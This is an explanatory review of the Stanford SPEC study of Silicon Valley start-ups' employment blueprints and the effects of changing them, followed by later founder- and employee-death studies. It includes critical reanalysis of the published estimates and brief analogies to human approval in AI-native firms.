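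Records this rich tend to come from organizations that became famous and lasted, so they are a poor guide to how often founders' plans survive. The Portuguese survey does include thousands of firms that closed within a year, but it has no information on what their founders wanted or who made decisions. Two firms with the same staff numbers and lifespan would look the same in the data, even if one kept all of its founder's way of working and the other kept none. To connect founders' ideas to what later happens in ordinary firms, researchers need to ask founders about those ideas, preferably while the firms are young.

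## The Stanford study: founder interviews and five employment blueprints

In the summer of 1994, three MBA students interviewed key people at 100 young companies in Silicon Valley and came back with audio tapes and written summaries. James Baron, who helped create the project, told the Stanford University News Service that most knowledge about managing employees came from studies of mature firms and bureaucracies. He and his colleagues asked founders what they had meant to build.

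### The firms

Baron and colleagues used two commercial directories to identify 676 Silicon Valley technology firms that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees. Most worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors or medical and biological technology. They set the age limit because people forget, and the size limit because a very small firm has little need for personnel systems. They excluded foreign-owned firms and divisions of larger companies, which might follow a parent company's practices.

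Baron and colleagues report that 109 of the 250 firms they approached in 1994 agreed to take part. In 1995, 42 of another 94 firms agreed, as did 22 of 32 very young firms found in the local business press. In total, 173 of 376 firms (46%) agreed. The researchers found little sign of systematic bias in which firms accepted the first invitations. However, they deliberately approached more young firms and more large ones, so the sample does not represent Silicon Valley firms as a whole.

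In 1997 and 1998 the researchers added more very young firms, including some internet companies, and eventually 186 chief executives agreed to take part. Nine of their firms turned out to be subsidiaries, three had been public from the start, and the researchers never completed the founder and chief executive interviews at another 18. Hannan and colleagues' 2006 paper compares the blueprints of the remaining 156 firms.

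The typical firm was six years old at the first visit, and about one in ten was older than the ten-year limit. Of the first 100 firms, 47 already had at least 100 employees. Many founders were therefore describing the beginnings of a company that had since grown much larger.

### The interviews

At each firm the students interviewed the chief executive for about 45 minutes. The chief executive then named the founder who could best describe the firm's origins and the manager who knew most about its personnel practices. The students usually interviewed the founder for an hour and the manager for an hour and a half. This was a sensible way to find people with good memories, though a chief executive might have steered the students towards a founder he agreed with.

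The students mainly wanted to learn from founders whether they had started out with any model for organizing the company, and they asked the chief executive the same question about the present. About two thirds of the founders in the first 100 firms could describe some kind of model, and almost half had a very clear one. Others rejected the idea. One said, "Models are a source of failure for start-ups," and added that a company should become successful first.

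The researchers read the transcripts without deciding in advance what to look for, and found that founders differed mainly on three matters. MIT Sloan's *Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*, a set of course slides, turns these into questions a manager could ask about any company: why people work there, what the company looks for in new hires, and how it knows that people are doing the right thing when the boss is away.

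To keep employees, founders relied on interesting work, money, or a family feeling, which the researchers called "love". They wanted to select people for their skills at an immediate task, their long-term potential, or their fit with the other employees. The three ways of keeping employees, three ways of selecting them, and four kinds of control (peers and culture, professional norms, formal procedures, and direct oversight) give 36 possible combinations.

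Five of the 36 combinations became the basic blueprints. In the table's invented examples, each firm needs an engineer to write software for a disk drive. The numbers are counts of founders, out of 156.

| Blueprint | Attachment, selection, control | Founders | Hiring and supervising the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work, skills, peers | 49 | The firm hires someone who has written disk-drive software before and wants a harder problem. Her teammates complain the same day if her code breaks theirs. |
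| Star | Work, potential, professional norms | 13 | The firm hires a brilliant new graduate who has never worked on a disk drive. She chooses her own method, and nobody asks for a weekly report. |
| Commitment | Love, fit, peers | 11 | The whole team has lunch with her first. The firm turns down a better programmer who seems likely to leave, and colleagues teach her how they do things. |
| Bureaucracy | Work, skills, formal procedures | 8 | The firm checks her experience against a written job description. She follows a documented design process and gets each stage signed off. |
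| Autocracy | Money, skills, direct oversight | 5 | The founder offers enough pay to attract someone who can do the job, tells her what to do each morning and checks it in the evening. |

The other 70 founders, or 45%, fitted none of the five blueprints exactly. In one family business, the founders recruited from the neighbourhood and their church and expected people to do any job that needed doing. They also made a salesman whose home and customers were both in Palo Alto drive some thirty miles to check in at the office by eight every morning.

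### Are the five blueprints real?

Some combinations would be common even if founders chose each answer independently. Most founders relied on interesting work, most hired for skills and most trusted peers to keep order, so many would end up in the engineering group by chance. Burton reports how many founders chose each of the 36 combinations in 154 firms, which allows a rough check. If the three answers were unrelated, there would be about 2 star firms, 4 commitment firms and 2 autocracies. She counted 13, 11 and 6, so these three look like real packages of ideas. The evidence is much weaker for engineering, where she counted 50 against an expected 41, and for bureaucracy, where she counted 8 against an expected 7.

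Burton also points out that all but two of the 154 firms either matched one of the five types or differed from one by a single answer. The same is true of 28 of the 36 possible combinations, so this is less impressive than it sounds.

The blueprints differed by industry, which is better evidence that the codes were not mostly noise. About 42% of the firms in medical technology and research began with the star model, compared with under 2% of firms in other industries. Many founders and scientists in medical technology came from universities, where people expect to work independently and employers hire for promise. Within industries, however, Burton found that a firm's business strategy did not help predict its blueprint. Founders who wanted to win a technology race were about as likely to choose any given model as founders who wanted to give better customer service.

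### Vague answers count as engineering

Almost every founder thought pay mattered, even those who thought exciting work mattered more, so the coders had to pick the answer that seemed dominant. When nothing clearly dominated, they recorded the default answers of work, skills and peer control, which together make up the engineering blueprint. Two senior researchers coded every firm separately and agreed in a large majority of cases. When they disagreed, they usually decided that the answer was unclear and again chose the default.

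The engineering group therefore includes both founders who wanted an engineering firm and some who had not thought much about it. Earlier coding suggests that the choice of classification rules mattered a good deal. In 1996, using only three kinds of control, Baron and colleagues found 16 pure commitment firms and 17 pure engineering firms among the roughly 69 they could code. Burton later counted 11 commitment firms and 50 engineering firms in a sample more than twice as large. Unless several commitment firms left the sample, the researchers must have reclassified at least five.

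Coding unclear answers as engineering by default is defensible when that is the standard way of organizing start-ups in a region, as it arguably was in Silicon Valley. But it can produce false changes in the data. Suppose a founder gives a rambling answer about hiring good people, and six years later the chief executive says clearly that the firm relies on written procedures. The coders would record a move from engineering to bureaucracy, even if the founder had wanted written procedures all along and failed to say so.

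### Which firms changed

Hannan and colleagues compared each founder's blueprint with that of the chief executive at the time of the interview. Each row below shows what became of the firms that started with one blueprint, and the last column gives the number of firms whose chief executive held that blueprint at the interview.

| Blueprint | Firms at founding | Kept it | Where the others went | Firms at the interview |
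|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 49 | 25 | 12 to bureaucracy, 11 to no type, 1 to autocracy | 37 |
| Star | 13 | 6 | 5 to no type, 1 to engineering, 1 to bureaucracy | 7 |
| Commitment | 11 | 7 | 4 to no type | 10 |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 | 2 to engineering, 1 to no type | 26 |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 | 2 to no type | 5 |
| No type | 70 | 48 | 9 to engineering, 8 to bureaucracy, 3 to commitment, 1 to star, 1 to autocracy | 71 |
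| All firms | 156 | 94 | 62 moved | 156 |

The number of firms with the bureaucracy blueprint rose from 8 to 26, while no other blueprint gained more than one firm. Twelve of the new bureaucracies had started with the engineering blueprint. Growth in employees is a likely reason, since two hundred engineers probably need rules to settle disagreements that a dozen could settle by talking. Baron and colleagues followed 25 personnel practices, such as written evaluations and staff training, and found that firms adopted 18 of them faster as they gained employees.

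Most SPEC founders began without formal procedures, and many firms added them within a few years. This bears on the claim that AI-native firms will keep whatever level of human control they start with. These firms might likewise add approval steps as they grow, although they could also write procedures that software carries out without anyone's approval.

No commitment firm became a bureaucracy, and no firm that started with another basic blueprint moved to commitment or star. The first result suggests that a family feeling may protect a firm from bureaucracy, but there were only eleven commitment firms. If each had been as likely to become a bureaucracy as an engineering firm was (12 in 49), there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did. Four of the eleven also moved to an unclassified mixture, which could have included formal procedures.

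The apparent stability of each blueprint also depends on the coding. Hannan, Burton and Baron (1996), in *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, found that star and commitment firms were less stable than engineering firms. In the 2006 table, however, 64% of commitment firms kept their blueprint, compared with 51% of engineering firms. The 1996 coding rules may explain the difference. Under those rules, any firm that relied on interesting work counted as an engineering firm unless it used professional control, so a firm that kept the interesting work and added written procedures would have stayed in the engineering group. In the later coding, this counts as a change of blueprint, and it is the most common one.

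### How many firms changed

The 2006 paper gives two counts of firms that changed blueprints, and they appear to conflict. In the table, 94 of the 156 firms (60%) had the same blueprint at both times, so 62 had changed. But for their statistical models, Hannan and colleagues coded 75 firms (48%) as changed.

The 13 extra firms probably come from the group with no type, though this explanation is not in the paper. The table counts 48 of these firms as unchanged because neither their founder nor their chief executive fitted a basic blueprint. A firm could have moved from one unclassified combination to another, for example by starting to hire for potential instead of fit, and still be among the 48. If 13 firms did this, the two counts agree.

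The count of 75 is the better measure of how many firms changed, and the results on failure and market value are based on it. However, only the table shows which blueprint replaced which.

Founders' and chief executives' blueprints matched in 94 firms, compared with about 46 expected if the two had been unrelated. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because in many firms the founder was still the chief executive. Baron and colleagues found no change in any of the three answers at 64% of firms still led by a founder, compared with 24% of firms with a chief executive from outside the founding team. So a recorded change often means that two people gave different answers, and it does not by itself prove that employees' working lives had changed.

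### Could founders have rewritten the past?

Founders described their original ideas several years after starting their companies, when they already knew how the companies had turned out. A founder whose firm now has forty managers might say that he always believed in procedures. He may be remembering correctly, or he may be inferring his early beliefs from how the firm developed.

In *Building the Iron Cage*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) found that founders' blueprints predicted a firm's current administrative intensity (its reliance on managers and administrators), while chief executives' blueprints did not. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, firms with bureaucratic founders ended up with more administration than firms with commitment founders, as the researchers had expected.

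The comparison helps test whether hindsight shaped the founder's answer, because the chief executive was describing the present and could see the same forty managers. If people fit their stories to the firm around them, her answer should have matched the number of managers at least as well as the founder's did. It matched less well, which is hard to explain if founders were simply basing their accounts of the past on the present firm.

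The argument has a gap, though, because a new chief executive may describe the firm she is trying to create. If the board hired her to bring order to a company with hardly any managers, she might talk about procedures that nobody had written yet. Her answer would then be a poor guide to the present, but the founder could still be rewriting the past. He might also be remembering the firm's third year as its first. His account would then fit the number of managers, but it would describe how the firm developed rather than what he originally intended.

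Two other findings make it less likely that founders invented their accounts wholesale. Some founders called their original models naïve or badly thought out, which people trying to look good don't usually do. The blueprints also matched what firms did early on. Within their first two years, commitment firms were more likely than "factory" firms (the 1996 label for firms that relied on money and close supervision) to check applicants' backgrounds and hold regular social events. Star firms were especially likely to grant stock options. Baron and colleagues compared three blueprints with the factory model on 11 such practices, and 9 of the 33 differences reached the lenient 10% level of statistical significance, where chance alone would produce about three. The dates when firms adopted these practices also relied partly on memory, but many came from personnel managers rather than founders.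 Baron and colleagues still call their findings on blueprint change "suggestive, not definitive", which seems right.

If the result on administration is sound, the founder's ideas continued to shape the make-up of the staff even after the person running the company no longer shared them. Similarly, an older firm might appoint a chief executive who wants software to make its decisions, and still employ the people who review those decisions years later. A researcher who interviewed only the chief executive could easily think the firm had already made the change.

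## The Stanford study: what followed a change of blueprint

To find out whether changing the blueprint had harmed firms, the SPEC researchers looked at employee turnover, revenue growth, which firms failed, which went public, and what happened to the value of those that did.

### Staff turnover

Baron and colleagues asked each firm's head of personnel for its turnover rate in every year from 1991 to 1994. Of 173 firms, 101 sent usable figures, covering 327 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year). Turnover averaged 13% a year, though in half of the firm-years it was 10% or less. A few firms had far higher turnover, so the researchers used the square root of turnover to keep these extreme values from dominating the analysis.

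They then counted how many of the three answers in the blueprint (attachment, selection and control) differed between the founder and the chief executive. Their simplest equation, which they estimated on 93 firms, is

*square root of turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × number of answers changed*

Squaring the predictions turns them back into percentages.

| Answers changed | Predicted square root | Predicted yearly turnover |
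|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.594 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 3.254 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 3.914 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 4.574 | 20.9% |

The gap between no changes and three changes is about 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues reported 3.92 points because they multiplied 0.660 by three and squared the result, but squaring a difference does not give the difference between two squares (5² − 3² is 16, while (5 − 3)² is 4). Their equation therefore implies an effect more than three times as large as the one they reported.

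The percentages in the table are recalculated from the published coefficients and are somewhat too low because they leave out residual variance, the spread of firms around the prediction. If two firms have turnover of 4% and 16%, their square roots average 3, and squaring that gives 9%, although their average turnover is 10%. The residual variance in this equation is about 2.9, so average turnover would be closer to 9.6% with no changes and 23.8% with three. The gap is still 14 points if the spread is the same in both groups.

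At the table's rates, a firm that started with 100 employees would still have 76 of them after four years if it changed nothing, and 39 if it changed all three answers. Most firms changed fewer than three answers, and the average was below one, so the rise of about four points for a single change is more typical. The slope fell only from 0.660 to 0.644 when the researchers controlled for the founder's blueprint and the firm's size, age, industry, financing and history of chief executives.

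Some of those chief executives were new, which could have unsettled employees by itself. Turnover rose in years when a firm changed its chief executive, but more than half of this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for blueprint change, and the rest could be due to chance. Weak evidence also suggested that changing the blueprint drove out more people when the first chief executive was still in charge. Baron and colleagues suggest that employees resent a broken understanding more when the person who made it breaks it.

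### Which changes raised turnover most

The effect on turnover depended on what a firm left and what it adopted. Turnover was especially high at firms that left the star or commitment blueprint for an unclassified mixture, and at firms that swapped one unclassified mixture for another. The largest group was 16 firms that started with the engineering blueprint or no clear type and became bureaucracies. They also had higher turnover than firms that changed nothing, but the difference was smaller and less certain.

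One firm switched from a bureaucracy blueprint to an engineering one, and its employee turnover was lower than at firms that kept their blueprint. Baron and colleagues conclude that employees' dislike of bureaucracy can outweigh the disruption of leaving it. They may be right, but one firm observed for three years is weak evidence. Its turnover could have been low because of its pay, its location or its boss. The result easily passes the usual test of statistical significance, but the test is unreliable here because it needs several such firms to estimate how much they vary.

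Firms that had always been bureaucracies also had low turnover, and no group of firms that kept another blueprint had clearly lower turnover. This surprised the researchers, who knew that Silicon Valley engineers disliked bureaucracy. They suggest that bureaucratic founders planned for growth and hired people who would be comfortable in a larger company. One such founder's first task as chief executive was to write the employee handbook.

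If this is the explanation, rules that exist from the beginning disrupt a firm less than rules it adds later. By analogy, an AI-native firm that expects to need human approval of its decisions one day might avoid some disruption by requiring it from the start.

### Who left

Firms reported how many people had left but not which ones, so Baron and colleagues looked at how long current employees had worked there. For each answer that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was 5.1 points higher.

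The comparison is informative because it holds the firm's recent turnover constant. Suppose two firms of 100 people each lose 20 employees in a year and hire 20 replacements. The first loses only recent hires and keeps all its veterans, while the second loses 20 veterans. Firms that had changed their blueprint looked more like the second firm.

They might also have looked like that because they were hiring quickly. A firm that grows from 100 employees to 150 in six months has many newcomers and a smaller share of veterans, even if no veteran leaves. Firms also often adopt formal procedures because they are growing. The researchers accounted for each firm's size at the start of the year but not for its hiring in the months just before the survey. They describe this part of the work as exploratory.

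### Revenue

For 54 firms with complete data, Baron and colleagues predicted revenue two years ahead from current revenue, recent turnover, employment growth, the firm's age and the number of answers changed. Firms with higher turnover grew more slowly. The coefficient again applies to square roots, so the difference in dollars depends on the firm. A firm otherwise expected to have revenue of $15.9 million would have about $12.9 million if its turnover had been 10 points higher.

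Firms that lost more people grew more slowly, but it is unclear whether firms that changed their blueprint did, even if the change drove people out. With turnover held constant, blueprint change had a positive coefficient, though chance could easily account for it. At face value, the estimates imply that three changed answers would add 1.62 to the square root of revenue (in units of $100,000) and 14 extra points of turnover would subtract 1.76, so the two effects would nearly cancel.

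### Failure

Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms until June 2001 and counted 28 failures. Across the wider sample, seven firms disbanded, 11 vanished without a telephone listing, website or news of a move, and there were 70 acquisitions. Many acquisitions were successes for the founders, so the researchers rated each one from press reports, without knowing the firm's blueprint. They counted 11 as failures because commentators described a firm near bankruptcy or a buyer who wanted only its assets. This makes 29 failures in the wider sample, one of which is excluded from the 28 because the firm had no usable interviews. Counting acquisitions with mixed reports as failures gave similar results.

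The researchers sorted the firms by whether they had changed their blueprint and whether they had appointed a chief executive from outside. The table compares each group with the 63 firms that had done neither. The figures for failure and listing are e raised to the power of the published coefficient. For example, the failure coefficient for firms that changed only their blueprint is 1.18, so their hazard of failure was about 3.25 times that of the 63 firms.

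| | Firms | Hazard of failure | Rate of listing | Monthly growth in market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed blueprint only | 33 | 3.3 times | 0.6 times | 5% lower |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 times | 1.6 times | 1% lower |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 times | 1.4 times | 3% lower |

Only the figures for failure and market value in the first and last rows are clearly different from no effect.

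Most of these firms could have survived even with a tripled hazard. If firms that keep their blueprint fail at 2% a year, for example, firms that change it would fail at 6.5%. After five years, about 90 of every 100 firms that kept their blueprint would be left, compared with about 71 of every 100 that changed it.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.52, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to about 9 times the hazard. If half of the firms had changed and the researchers had followed both halves for equally long, a ratio of about three would mean roughly 21 failures among the firms that changed and 7 among the others. If four of those 21 had been in the other group, the ratio would have been about 1.5. The model also estimates 21 effects from 28 failures, while an old rule of thumb is to have about ten failures per effect.

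Hannan and colleagues had predicted that appointing an outsider would do less damage than changing the blueprint, and the results lean that way. But only 18 firms appointed an outsider and kept the blueprint, and the 95% range for their hazard of failure runs from about a sixth of the comparison group's to nearly five times it, which easily includes a tripling. The data don't clearly show that outsiders raised the risk of failure, but they don't rule it out either.

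None of the 11 firms founded on the commitment blueprint failed, including the four that later changed it. The published test statistic for this result is very large, but mainly because having no failures in the group pushes the estimated hazard towards zero. About 18% of all the firms failed. If each commitment firm had faced that same risk, there would have been about an 11% chance that none of them failed, so the result could well be luck.

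In the published estimates, firms with bureaucratic founders had a somewhat lower hazard of failure than engineering firms, and those with autocratic founders had a higher one, but neither difference was statistically significant. In an article publicizing the study for Stanford's business school, Rigoglioso (2007) nevertheless reported Hannan's view that bureaucratic and autocratic models led to the greatest failure rates.

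### Listing and market value

Many employees of young technology firms held shares or options, and a stock-market listing was usually their chance to make money from them. Hannan and colleagues expected a change of blueprint to make a listing less likely. Among 119 firms that were still private, 42 listed during the study, and they found no significant difference between firms that had changed and firms that had not. Firms that changed only their blueprint listed at an estimated 0.6 times the comparison rate, but the range around that estimate runs from about an eighth to nearly three times, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

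Changing the blueprint also made no clear difference to a firm's value at the end of its first day of trading. After that, monthly growth in value was about 5% lower at firms that had changed their blueprint without appointing an outsider. Hannan and colleagues compounded this over 36 months and calculated that a firm with a stable blueprint would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed (1.05³⁶ ≈ 5.8). Rigoglioso reported this as long-term valuations "nearly six times lower".

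No group of firms was actually observed to be 5.8 times as valuable as another. The figure is a projection, and it leaves out part of the researchers' own equation, in which each month's value depends on the previous month's:

*log of value this month = 0.98 × log of value last month − 0.05 if the blueprint changed + other terms*

The multiplier of 0.98 means that 2% of any existing gap, measured in logs, closes every month. If it were exactly 1, each month's loss would be permanent and the gap after 36 months would be 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, a ratio of about six. With 0.98, earlier losses partly fade, so the gap is 0.05 × (1 − 0.98³⁶) / 0.02, or about 1.29, a ratio of 3.6. Hannan and colleagues treated 0.98 as close enough to 1, which is reasonable for one month but not for 36. If we also allow for the uncertainty in the 5%, the ratio could be from about 1.4 to 9.5.

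Even the 3.6 figure is somewhat doubtful. If the 42 listed firms were divided like the whole sample, only about nine had changed their blueprint without appointing an outsider. The period also included the internet boom and the crash that began in 2000, when a few firms could rise or fall enough to move an average. Some of the gap may also reflect which firms made acquisitions. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so a firm that issues new shares to buy a competitor raises its market value even if its shareholders gain nothing.

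### Did changing the blueprint cause the harm?

The researchers knew that a firm had changed its blueprint by the time of the interview, but not when. This is a serious problem for the turnover data, because the turnover may have caused the change. A firm might, for example, have lost many people in 1992 and changed its blueprint in 1994 to stop the losses.

Baron and colleagues answer that interviewees often described changes of culture as disruptive but never mentioned one as a response to turnover. They also argue that some of the changes make no sense as a remedy, since a firm losing engineers would be unlikely to move to autocracy to keep them. Replacing a chief executive also had a smaller effect on turnover once they accounted for blueprint change, as they would expect if people leave because of the new chief executive's ideas.

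The interview evidence is useful, although nobody seems to have asked about turnover directly. The argument about remedies assumes that managers respond sensibly, but a founder who has just lost half his engineers may well start supervising the rest more closely, though only one firm in the data became an autocracy in this way. The last argument is consistent with causation in either direction, because high turnover could lead a board to replace the chief executive, and the new one could then change the blueprint.

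The timing is clearer in the failure data. Hannan and colleagues compared blueprints at the interview and counted only failures after the firm entered the sample, so a failure in 1999 cannot have caused a change they had recorded in 1995. Some firms in the "unchanged" group probably changed after their interview without the researchers knowing. If change is harmful, this would make the estimated effect too small.

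Even if a firm changed its blueprint before it failed, something else may have caused both. A firm that is running out of money may change how it manages people and then fail for lack of money. Hannan described something similar to Rigoglioso. He said investors sometimes pushed firms towards tighter controls during a financial crunch, and that such changes were "frequently made as a cost-cutting measure".

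The researchers tried to rule this out in several ways. They looked for characteristics that predicted a change of blueprint and found only industry, revenue and age. Blueprint change still predicted higher turnover after they accounted for layoffs, lawsuits, financial turmoil and executive departures that founders had reported, and for falls in employment of 10% or more. Hannan and colleagues add that if the change had been a sign of hidden weakness, investors should have noticed and paid less for the firm on its first day of trading.

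These checks would detect a visible crisis but could miss a shortage of cash. Two firms can each have revenue of $5 million while one has enough cash for three years and the other for four months. The revenue data were also poor, because the researchers found no figure for about a third of the months and entered zero for them. The argument about investors applies only to firms healthy enough to go public, and a weakness unnoticed on the first day may become obvious by the second year.

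An invented example shows how closely hidden trouble would have to be linked to changing the blueprint to explain the result. Suppose 40 of 100 firms are short of money and 40% of those fail, while only one in 15 of the other 60 fails. Suppose also that changing the blueprint has no effect. If 35 of the troubled firms and 15 of the healthy ones change, 15 of the 50 firms that changed will fail, compared with 5 of the 50 that didn't, and the failure rate will appear to triple. That requires a very close link between trouble and change. With a looser link, where 30 troubled firms and 20 healthy ones change, the failure rate appears to double. Hidden trouble therefore seems unlikely to explain the entire effect, but it could easily explain a good part of it.

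An average effect could also hide changes that helped. Hannan and colleagues tested every type of move between blueprints, and the only apparent benefit they found was that leaving the star blueprint made going public more likely. They argue that their sample was large enough to reveal other benefits because it revealed strong effects in very small groups. But one of the strongest of those effects was the absence of failures among 11 commitment firms, which is weak evidence that the sample could reveal subtle effects.

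We also don't know what would have happened to the firms that changed if they had stayed as they were. Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows, but that switching to them from a star or commitment blueprint is dangerous. A star firm with 300 employees and no procedures may have been in danger whether or not it changed. Baron and colleagues suggest more cautiously that keeping a second-best model may sometimes be better than repeatedly switching to whichever model is best at the time.

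The study covered only Silicon Valley firms, from 1991 to 2001. Hannan and colleagues report that their main conclusions held in both the boom and the bust, although splitting 28 failures between the two periods leaves few in each. They also note that the local labour market was extraordinarily tight, so employees who disliked a change could easily leave.

This matters for older firms that are thinking of letting software make decisions. Where people can't easily find another job, fewer would probably leave when a firm changed its way of working, and SPEC's results would then overstate how hard conversion is. Loan officers in a town with one bank, for example, can't quit as easily as engineers in Palo Alto could in 1996.

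### Replication

No replication of SPEC's findings on blueprint change appears to have been published. The turnover, failure and market-value results do not independently confirm one another, because they come from overlapping sets of firms and use the same coding of the same interviews. If the coders misread a founder's answers in 1994, the mistake affects every result that includes that founder's firm.

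This is normal for research on new firms. In *Replication Studies in Entrepreneurship*, Krieweth, Kruse and colleagues (2026) searched for every replication published in the field up to December 2025 and found 58. Only two original studies had been replicated twice. One project they reviewed tried to reproduce 19 studies based on a large survey of people starting businesses and matched the results of only six, partly because the original studies were poorly documented. Krieweth and colleagues suggest that researchers have little reason to repeat old work because journals prefer new ideas. They searched only for papers that mentioned entrepreneurship, so they could have missed a replication in a sociology journal.

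A convincing replication of SPEC would need several hundred firms, the date of each change of blueprint, and a record of the firm's cash at the time. Even a simple reanalysis of the original data could show how many of the 28 failed firms had changed blueprint, and whether the tripled hazard still appears in a model with five effects instead of 21.

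## Personnel records and founder deaths: later tests in young firms

SPEC's data could not show when a firm changed its blueprint or rule out hidden financial trouble as a cause of failure. Some later studies of young firms used records of who held each job and when, which at least show the order of events. Others looked at firms where a founder or an early employee had died, because firms don't choose such losses.

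These studies bear on two claims that are easy to confuse, that founders affect how well a firm performs and that the structures they set up outlast them. Suppose Alder Credit's founder dies in 2000. If lending falls by a third and her successor stops requiring a second officer to sign each loan, she mattered to the firm's performance but her structure didn't last. The structure could also last without the firm needing her, if lending holds steady and two officers go on signing every loan.

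### The first person in a job

M. Diane Burton, one of the SPEC researchers, and Christine Beckman studied how the first person to hold a job shapes it for the next. A start-up's first head of marketing has no predecessor to copy and largely defines the job. A company selling laboratory instruments, for example, might hire a chemist who mostly explains the instruments to other chemists and leaves the advertising to an agency. When she leaves, the company can hire another chemist or, as most companies would, someone who has spent a career in marketing.

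Burton and Beckman (2007) found that successors were least likely to leave if they resembled the first person to hold the job and also had the background people normally expect for it. Successors who resembled the first holder had lower turnover even when their background was unusual for the job, so the firm's own history seemed to matter more than outside expectations. For example, if a chemist first held a marketing job, a second chemist would probably stay longer than a marketing professional.

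The order of events is clear here, but the product could explain the result. If only a chemist can sell these instruments, both chemists suit the work, and the marketing professional would have struggled even as the first person in the job. Or the second chemist might be a friend of the first and stay because she likes the people.

If the result reflects an imprint, it supports the claim about lasting structures, and the imprint could either protect or undermine human control. For example, if the first head of credit at an AI-native lender spent all day tuning software, a successor who wanted to read loan files might not stay long.

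### Founding teams and later teams

Beckman and Burton (2008), in *Founding the Future*, followed top management teams from founding to stock-market listing to compare two views of how young firms develop. On the life-cycle view, growing firms meet the same problems at the same stages, so they end up with similar managers. Two engineers who start a company, for example, will have to hire a finance chief before it goes public. On the path-dependent view, the first team limits what later teams can look like. The engineers may know no good finance people, be poor judges of them, and put off creating the post.

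The results favoured path dependence. The founders' earlier work experience and how they first divided up the jobs helped predict the experience and structure of later top teams. Some of this link could arise simply because founders stayed on the team. If two founding engineers are still on a team of five when the firm lists, at least 40% of the team are engineers, even if the founders had no influence on who else joined. Both studies also drew on the SPEC firms, so they extend SPEC's evidence more than they test it independently.

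### Founders who died in Norway

Comparing firms that have lost a founder with firms that haven't is usually misleading, because founders tend to leave for reasons connected with the business. Investors may push a founder out when sales fall, or a founder may leave after selling the firm for a large sum. A founder's death usually has little to do with the firm's prospects, so studying firms whose founders died comes closer to an experiment.

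Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied nearly 1,500 founder deaths in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022). According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the deaths occurred among 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and the study counted anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm at its founding as an entrepreneur. The deaths hurt small start-ups mainly by causing them to close and larger ones mainly by slowing their growth. The average effect on the larger firms' sales was about 60%.

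*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), an earlier version of the work, covered only 205 deaths, all of founders who had owned more than half of their firm. These founders were older and wealthier than average, so the researchers paired each of their firms with one that had started in the same year and looked similar at the start, but whose founder did not die, and compared how the two changed. If sales fell from 10 million kroner to 6 million at the firm that lost its founder and rose from 10 million to 12 million at the matched firm, the estimated loss would be 6 million, because sales at the first firm would probably also have risen to 12 million had its founder lived. Four or five years after the death, the firms that had lost their founders showed no sign of catching up.

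The Norwegian evidence supports the claim that founders matter to performance but leaves open whether their structures last. Becker and Hvide give the example of a small restaurant whose founder has picked the street corner, the menu and the staff. For most of the firms they studied, their results count against the possibility that anyone competent could run the business once those decisions are made. But performance can fall even if the founder's structures survive. A successor could keep every dish and still lose half the customers, who came because the founder knew their names.

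Becker and Hvide tested whether any sudden change of leader does as much damage as a founder's death. They compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who had not, and found that the founders' deaths did much more harm. This is a good check but not a perfect one, since a firm that has already replaced its founder may have learned to depend less on any one person.

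### Early employees who died in the United States

Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, extended the method to ordinary employees. They used US Census records covering more than 6 million start-ups founded between 1990 and 2015. Because the payroll records don't identify founders, the researchers counted a corporation's three best-paid people in the first year as founders, provided they were there in the first quarter. For a business with a single owner, they counted the owner and the two best-paid employees. Everyone else on the payroll in the first year was an "early joiner".

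The researchers found roughly 25,000 start-ups where one of these people had died, aged 60 or younger, in the firm's first six years. They matched each to another firm with the same founding year, detailed industry, state and legal form. The matched firms also had a similar number of first-year people still working there, of similar average age, because a death is more likely in a firm with more or older staff. Neither the American nor the Norwegian researchers found that the affected firms had been falling behind before the death, as could have happened if a long illness had weakened them.

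The table gives the estimated losses relative to the twins. The last row leaves out firms that closed.

| | Early joiner died | Founder died |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, firms aged 0–5 at the death | 6% lower | 25% lower |
| Employment, firms aged 6–11 | 10% lower | 24% lower |
| Revenue, firms aged 0–5 | 6% lower | 29% lower |
| Revenue, firms aged 6–11 | 10% lower | 28% lower |
| Employment, surviving firms only | 3.5% lower | 6.9% lower |

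Much of the difference between the columns comes from closures. Choi and colleagues report that firms were about 26% more likely to close within a year of losing a founder, and 2% more likely after losing an early joiner. Their method estimates differences in probability, so these figures are presumably percentage points. In that case, if 10% of the twins closed in that year, about 36% of the firms that lost a founder would have.

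Closures also make the founder percentages in the first four rows hard to interpret. To include firms that fall to zero employees, the researchers divided each firm's change in employment by the average of its old and new levels, and later converted the estimates to percentages. If one of four ten-employee firms closes and the others stay the same size, total employment falls by 25%. On the researchers' measure, the closed firm scores −10/5 = −2 and the others score 0. The average is −0.5, which their formula converts to a fall of 40%. However, a closed firm stays in the data only for the year it closes, which understates a permanent loss. The early-joiner figures are less affected because few firms close after losing an early joiner.

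The death of an early joiner still reduced employment and revenue ten years later. But when someone hired in the second year died, the effect peaked within two years and was no longer statistically significant by the fifth.

Choi and colleagues use organization capital, meaning the norms, routines and tacit knowledge particular to one firm, to explain why a person hired in month eleven should matter for a decade when one hired in month thirteen does not. They argue that first-year staff create much of this capital and carry it in their heads, which would fit a short sensitive period at founding. A first-year hire may also simply be a larger part of the firm, since a start-up still hiring in its second year has probably grown. An early joiner's death reduced employment more when five or fewer of the first-year team were left, and the extra loss was almost three times the whole loss in larger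 teams.

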